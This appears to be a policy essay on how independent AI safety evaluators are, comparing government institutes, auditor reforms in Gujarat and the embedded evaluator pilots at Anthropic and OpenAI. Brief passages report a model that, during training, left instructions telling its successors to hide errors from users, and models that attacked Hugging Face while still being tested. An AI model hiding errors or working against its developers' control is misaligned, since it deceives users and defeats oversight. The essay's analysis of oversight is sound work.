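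Another option is to put the testers under Congress. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that Congress may create independent agencies "to assist it with its functions", according to Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*. The head of the Government Accountability Office already serves a 15-year term, and the president can't dismiss him. But in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) the Supreme Court held that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws. An evaluator under Congress could test a model and publish the results, but it couldn't block a release, and it might need someone else to force a reluctant company to hand over a model.

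American constitutional law therefore makes it much easier to protect a safety body's independence when it takes measurements than when it holds a veto. Tucker's principles for delegation also favor protecting measurement over a veto, though for quite different reasons.

A statute would also do little for CAISI without money. The House Science Committee advanced a bill on the centre in June 2026, but its main champion, Jay Obernolte, said it was impossible to know yet how much CAISI needed. Roll Call (2026) reported that he offered, then withdrew, an amendment to remove a cap on the number of technical experts CAISI could hire. The House draft would give CAISI the extra job of certifying outside auditors of AI companies, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

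### Inspectors general and weapons testers

Two American examples show how such protections hold up when a president or cabinet secretary tests them. A 1978 law requires inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal departments, to report to Congress as well as to the head of their department, who usually can't stop their audits. The president can dismiss them but must give Congress 30 days' notice and, since 2022, detailed reasons for each dismissal.

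On January 24, 2025, Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email without giving Congress the required month's notice. Eight of them sued, and in September a federal judge ruled that Trump had broken the law. She refused to reinstate them because he could notify Congress and dismiss them again a month later. Later that year the White House budget office withheld money from the council that supports inspectors general, and some of their websites went offline.

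Unlike the inspectors general, Lisa Cook kept her job during her case. The main difference is that her statute required a good reason for dismissal, while theirs required only an explanation. A duty to explain still gives some protection if legislators care about the explanation. Ronald Reagan also dismissed the inspectors general when he took office in 1981, but he rehired several after members of Congress complained. Congress did much less to uphold that duty in 2025.

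The Pentagon's operational test office had stronger formal protection. Congress created it in 1983 because it didn't trust the armed services to evaluate the weapons they were buying. The Senate confirms the office's director, who reports to Congress every year. A major weapon normally can't go into full production until the office has reported on how the weapon performs in realistic conditions.

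In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the Pentagon's weapons-testing office from 94 people to 46 and ended its contractor support. He said much of its work was redundant, and the Pentagon expected to save over $300 million a year. CNN reported that the cuts came soon after the office had decided to oversee tests of Golden Dome, the president's planned missile shield. The timing doesn't prove a connection, and a large test office can duplicate work. But Hegseth could make the cuts without overruling any of the office's findings or breaking the law that created it, and they left about half as many people to do the checks that the law still required.

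These cases are a biased sample, since people rarely write about the watchdogs a president leaves alone, and Trump did leave a few inspectors general in place. But they still show which protections are weak. Congress could have set a minimum number of staff for the test office, and it could set one for CAISI instead of capping the number of experts.

### A statutory institute or a minister's team

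The best argument for keeping a safety body under a minister is speed. In 2023 the British government had a team hiring researchers within months of announcing it. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could first fine a frontier developer in August 2026. Its original proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models, so negotiators had to add them while the technology was changing. A statute written this year that lists particular tests could be just as out of date in five years.

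Ministers can also give testers access to classified information. To test whether a model can help attack a power station, testers need to know how states attack power stations now, and intelligence agencies share that more readily with people inside the government's security system. Testers need security clearance to receive this information, but they can be cleared without working for a minister. Staff at the US Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, already handle classified material.

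Companies may trust a minister's team more than they would a regulator. Reich thought that cooperating was in their interest anyway. If a government body tests a model, the developer can say that it isn't judging its own work, and it may be better able to defend itself if someone later sues. This benefit depends on outsiders believing the testers, and they have less reason to believe an institute that the government can silence. Even companies that dislike regulation therefore have some reason to want the testers protected. Reich also worried that the public would treat a few narrow tests as a certificate of safety, and greater trust in the testers would make that mistake more likely.

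Political backing is the most valuable thing a minister offers, but also the least reliable. British testers got early promises of access in 2023 partly because the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, took a personal interest. A statutory institute without powerful supporters could lose its funding, as the Office of Technology Assessment did when Congress stopped paying for it. But CAISI was under a minister throughout 2026 and still lost two directors and, reportedly, its right to publish.

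In another field, Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility is a compromise between independence and accountability. The office, which has had a legal basis since 2011, forecasts the public finances and judges whether the government is likely to meet its own targets. The government chooses those targets, and the office can't stop a budget. The chancellor appoints the chair, but a committee of MPs must approve the appointment and any dismissal. The chair is still accountable for how the office works. Richard Hughes resigned as chair in December 2025 after the office accidentally published its forecasts online before the chancellor's budget speech.

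An AI institute could work in much the same way. Ministers would set its priorities and the acceptable level of risk, while the law would protect its director, guarantee its access to models and require it to publish a summary of each test. A minister who withheld a summary for security reasons would have to explain why to a parliamentary committee. Kyle said in 2024 that the government would give Britain's institute more independence by law, but the institute still has no statute of its own.

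The United States can't copy this arrangement exactly after *Slaughter*, because the president may be able to dismiss the director even if Congress passes a law against it. It could instead keep CAISI in the Commerce Department, where it can work quickly with companies and the NSA, and set up a smaller team under Congress to repeat some of its tests. The president couldn't dismiss that team, but it would need its own funding and access to the models. If CAISI's published results then became more reassuring than the second team's, Congress would have a reason to ask why.

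## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

Outside organisations, as well as governments, can supply a second team to repeat the first team's tests. Some AI companies have begun to let evaluators from these organisations work in their offices. A company's chief executive can't dismiss these evaluators or decide their bonuses, but can choose which organisation to invite and whether to invite it back. An organisation that gets most of its work this way may therefore be less independent, even though the company doesn't employ its evaluators.

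### Who pays the auditors of polluting factories

The strongest test of who should choose and pay an auditor took place in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there that are likely to pollute heavily must have an outside auditor measure their emissions each year for the state regulator, and traditionally each factory chose and paid its own. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment on 473 of these factories. The researchers and the regulator randomly assigned about half of them to new rules.

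The researchers randomly assigned auditors to the plants under the new rules, so those plants couldn't choose their own. A central pool paid each auditor a fixed fee high enough to cover proper measurements. Independent engineers then repeated a random sample of the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke, when the true figure was 59%. A suspicious number of their readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant had complied. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules at the same time were more truthful under the new ones, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest people.

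Pollution also fell by about 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants. The regulator could close a plant or cut off its water and electricity, but it usually reserved these penalties for the worst offenders, so accurate reports put those plants at the greatest risk. If the regulator had been unable to punish anyone, the reports might have become more accurate without reducing pollution.

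The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the plants got random assignment, central payment and rechecking together. The effect of each change may also depend on the others. An auditor with a guaranteed fee has no reason to please the plant, but without rechecking he could invent the readings instead of climbing the chimney to take them. An auditor who still needed the plant's business might falsify readings despite the risk of an occasional recheck. The bonus for accuracy came a year after the other changes, which makes its effect somewhat easier to see, although by then the auditors also had a year's experience of the new system.

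Randomly assigned evaluators may still get better results by choosing what they examine. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) describes how Gujarat's pollution regulator doubled its inspections of some plants and assigned the extra visits at random. Compliance improved only slightly, because the regulator's staff could guess which plants were dirty better than chance. The paper estimates that inspections chosen by the regulator would reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. A good arrangement for AI might therefore prevent the company from choosing the evaluator, but let the evaluator choose what to examine.

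### Accenture at Anthropic

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to the company. Within weeks, Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The evaluators are supposed to observe training, talk to staff and examine how Anthropic builds and uses its models.

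This is generous access, but Anthropic chose the evaluator and pays it directly. Anthropic and Accenture also have a joint business group, announced in December 2025, to help other companies use Claude. If Accenture reported that Claude is dangerous, its own customers might stop buying its help with Claude, so it could lose money even if Anthropic never complained. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

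Financial auditing shows why an evaluator's financial ties to a company might be a concern. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other work there. Enron collapsed the following year after concealing large debts. In 2002 Congress banned auditors of listed companies from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and made a committee of the board, instead of the executives, responsible for hiring auditors. Nobody has shown that the consulting fees caused Andersen's failures, but such fees give an auditor another reason to keep a client happy, which makes the auditor harder to trust.

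Accenture has advantages over a small charity. It can assign many people to the work, and its fee from Anthropic is probably a tiny part of its income. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with non-profits, which would use their own money. It accepts that nobody has settled the standards for evaluators' access, reporting and funding.

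Evaluators who take no money can still depend on the company. Under an unpaid agreement, METR assessed whether Claude Opus 5.5 could speed up AI research, but Tom's Guide notes that Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. METR disclosed this, so readers can allow for it, though they can't tell how the summary would have read without Anthropic's edits.

### Four organisations at OpenAI

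Sam Altman responded to Amodei's pledge the same day. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reproduces his post, in which he called independent evaluators with "employee-like access" a great idea and promised that OpenAI would do the same. On November 16, OpenAI announced its first agreements, with four organisations.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will assess the quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour. Apollo Research, which specialises in detecting deception by AI models, will investigate whether models might secretly work against their developers. Goodfire, which builds tools for examining what happens inside a model, will help monitor and debug training.

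Goodfire's work is closer to consulting than to checking, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Thezvi relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal may mean that Goodfire cares about its independence. But a company can't credibly check a customer it might later sell itself to, so Goodfire would be wise to rule out a sale while the work continues.

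According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), these evaluators can study a model long before it is finished, and the problem behind the Hugging Face attack arose at that stage. In another case, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol had started during training to leave instructions advising its successors to hide errors from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. An evaluator given only a few days with the finished model might never have discovered this.

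They also have more time than outsiders brought in for a single investigation. Mother Jones, whose publisher is suing OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site in total. The investigators had so much material to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers.

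### Apollo's terms

Apollo's agreement is the best place to see how such access works in detail. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six of its staff would work within OpenAI for four months. They are to assess four claims:

- training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control;
- demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
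- people could detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo can study relevant code and data, read records of training runs that include the model's reasoning and rewards, and question versions of the model saved at different points in training. OpenAI limits this access to agreed claims, models and periods. It may withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but it promised not to withhold anything merely because it makes the company look bad.

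That promise is hard to enforce. Suppose Apollo asks for the logs of a failed safety test, and OpenAI replies that they would reveal how it trains its models. The reply may be true and also convenient for OpenAI. An outsider who can't see the logs can't tell whether OpenAI would have released them if the test had gone well. The promise would be much more valuable if a third party with access to the logs decided whether OpenAI could withhold them.

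OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names. Boise State Public Radio reported that if any other employee approaches the evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An engineer worried about her manager's project is unlikely to approach them under that rule. This may be the most damaging restriction, because evaluators can request a document only if they suspect it exists, and employees are often the ones who can tell them.

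Apollo usually can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a weekend in August. Apollo can publish this if the logs confirm it. If the logs fall outside the agreed period, Apollo needs OpenAI's confirmation. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but readers may never learn about the monitor.

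There is a reasonable case for checking what employees say, since they can be wrong or repeat gossip. Journalists also look for a second source, but they don't usually need it to be the subject of the story, and they can choose where else to look.

Apollo plans to publish two reports. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can therefore tell the public that a model failed a test, but might not be able to give other researchers enough detail to check whether the test was sound.

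### Employee-like access

The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October thought these terms broke Altman's promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled that in his last week at the company he saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access, and asked colleagues why they were having these conversations when Altman had already promised access. Boise State Public Radio quotes another, Tomek Korbak, calling the promise "just an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to withdraw quietly.

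Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that no evaluator could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. The Slack messages matter because they record what staff said before they knew anyone would check. thezvi added that none of the four assessments tests whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which is where OpenAI failed most visibly in 2026.

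OpenAI replied that nobody had yet established standards for embedded evaluations, that it expected to deepen the relationships over time, and that evaluators could ask to speak to other employees. Its head of frontier assurance, Lama Ahmad, described the access as deep and concentrated on the most sensitive tools and models. These statements can all be true without evaluators having the kind of access an employee has, and Transluce itself wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's.

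Apollo and OpenAI were disagreeing in public within three weeks. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, said this mischaracterised the initial access and that he was disappointed by an attempt to influence decisions during the talks. He said the evaluators had access to the company's largest training run, transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more.

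The two statements are more compatible than they seem. OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run is a sensible place to begin, but it is still one part of one model's training. Whether it is enough depends on the claim being assessed. Apollo could learn a lot about what that run encouraged, but very little about whether models have attempted subversion during internal use, because that happens outside the run.

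Nightingale concluded in a memo that the access was insufficient for the claims Apollo was supposed to assess, and expected Apollo to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion. But Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that neither side had publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI refused. Chen was describing initial access, so OpenAI could still settle the dispute by extending that access.

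Apollo's complaint also shows why its independence matters. An employee who accused the research chief of shrinking a safety test would seriously risk her job. Meinke could lose the pilot, but OpenAI can't fire him. Outside evaluators therefore provide some of the independence that employees lack, at least when the evaluators are willing to lose access.

### Compared with Gujarat

The table compares the two AI programmes with the new rules in Gujarat.

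| | Gujarat's new rules | Anthropic and Accenture | OpenAI's pilots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Random assignment | Anthropic chose Accenture | OpenAI chose the organisations and approves Transluce's embedded staff |
| Payment | A fixed fee from a central pool | Anthropic pays directly | Transluce takes no fee, and OpenAI covers its computing costs |
| Access | The auditor measures the plant's emissions | Promised at the level of an employee | Agreed models, records and staff |
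| Publication | The report goes to the regulator | Standards still unsettled | Evaluators write their own reports, but OpenAI can seek redactions |
| Termination | The plant can't replace the auditor | Promised as permanent, under a contract with Anthropic | Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks and Apollo's four months |

Anthropic's programme looks better on access and termination, though its promises are less detailed than OpenAI's terms. OpenAI's arrangement with Transluce looks better on payment. Both companies choose their own evaluators, the kind of arrangement that the Gujarat reform changed first.

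Transluce takes no fee, but it isn't fully independent, because access to unreleased models is valuable to a research laboratory. OpenAI and Transluce plan a longer assessment with broader access in early 2027, but haven't settled the details. Transluce is therefore writing its first report while hoping that OpenAI will invite it back. Ministers had similar leverage over regulators, and used it when they declined to reappoint those who caused them trouble.

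To limit the damage, Transluce will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. It can take disputes to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and will give the committee the unredacted report, which should help directors who seem to have few staff of their own. But the agreement forbids Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The models that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested, so a similar danger could appear in the committee's copy of the report but not in the public one.

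Delays can also make publication less effective. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix findings before publication. Such a delay is normal for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but the public could end up reading a warning about whether a model should be released only after its release.

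AI companies could copy much of the Gujarat design, although there are few qualified evaluators and companies have to keep out spies. An outside body could draw an evaluator at random from a short list, after letting the company exclude individuals on security grounds with written reasons. Even four names would be enough, because the draw is meant to keep an evaluator's chance of work next year from depending on this year's report. An evaluator needs months to learn a company's systems, so a single assignment of two or three years would probably be better than a new draw every few months.

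Neither company has announced anything like Gujarat's random rechecks. AI evaluations would be harder to recheck than smoke measurements, since two honest evaluators can disagree about whether a model was trying to deceive anyone. Rechecks are still possible for routine work. If an evaluator cleared 10,000 transcripts and missed bad behaviour in 2% of them, a second team that reread 200 at random would have about a 98% chance of drawing at least one of the missed cases. If only one of the 10,000 transcripts showed the behaviour, the chance would be 2%. Random rechecks can therefore catch careless evaluators but are unlikely to find rare dangers.

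### Laws that require an audit

All these programmes are voluntary, so a company can end them or let them expire. Illinois has made outside audits a legal duty for large AI developers. Unlike Altman's and Amodei's promises, this duty is binding, so a company can't respond to a bad report by giving up audits. But requiring an audit doesn't stop a company from choosing its auditor. Gujarat's old rules also required audits, and most of the reports that mattered were false.

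Legislators usually let the company choose its auditor and require it to pay. California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 but the governor vetoed, would have required developers of the largest models to hire their own auditors every year. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to pay for a yearly audit, but it bars auditors who have recently sold the platform other services related to the subject of the audit, forbids fees that depend on the result, and makes the platform change its auditor after ten years. Similar rules could have kept Accenture from evaluating Anthropic while the two ran a joint business.

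California's AB 1405, a bill introduced in 2025, would make AI auditors enrol with a state agency before carrying out audits that state law requires, and would let anyone report an enrolled auditor for misconduct. Because such rules bind auditors rather than developers, they could stop a company from hiring a firm with a record of false reports but not from choosing the most lenient firm on the register. A list of approved auditors would also make that choice look more respectable. The House draft that would have CAISI certify auditors has the same weakness.

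A legislature could fix this by charging each large developer a fee based on its computing power, putting the money into a common fund, and having a regulator assign auditors from the register. Developers would still pay for their own oversight, but the amount wouldn't depend on what the auditor found. The regulator would also need protection from pressure, because a minister who chose the auditors could pick lenient ones for companies he liked.

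### The White House accord and the planned standards body

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to strengthen their internal controls, hire an outside auditor and make a board committee responsible for safety. The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit. Each company is left to find its own auditor.

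The accord may still have had some effect. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presented its November pilots as partly a way to keep this commitment. But the accord requires less than Altman promised on September 12. thezvi noticed that OpenAI's announcement mentioned the accord and not Altman's pledge, which lets the company meet the weaker promise while saying less about the stronger one.

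The most ambitious private plan is for a standards body. ETV Bharat, citing The Information, reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hoped to set one up by early 2027, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would turn the companies' public safety commitments into practical benchmarks and help developers test models before release. The companies were also considering whether the body should assess models itself. They had approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI, to run it.

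Such a body could come closer to the Gujarat design than anything the companies do separately. If all three paid into one fund and the body assigned the evaluators, an evaluator who criticised OpenAI wouldn't lose her next job at Google. The companies also have some reason to want their rivals checked strictly. But they share an interest in low standards, and they would choose the first chief executive and supply the money. The body could therefore check each company strictly against thresholds that were set to suit all of them.

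Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has compared his own proposal for a standards body to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. FINRA is a private organisation funded by its members, but American law requires most brokers to join, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. FINRA can fine brokers or bar them from the industry. The companies' plan, as reported, would keep the new body independent of government, so it would lack that power unless legislators later granted it. Mark Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards, and Meta could stay out of the new body unless a law required it to join.
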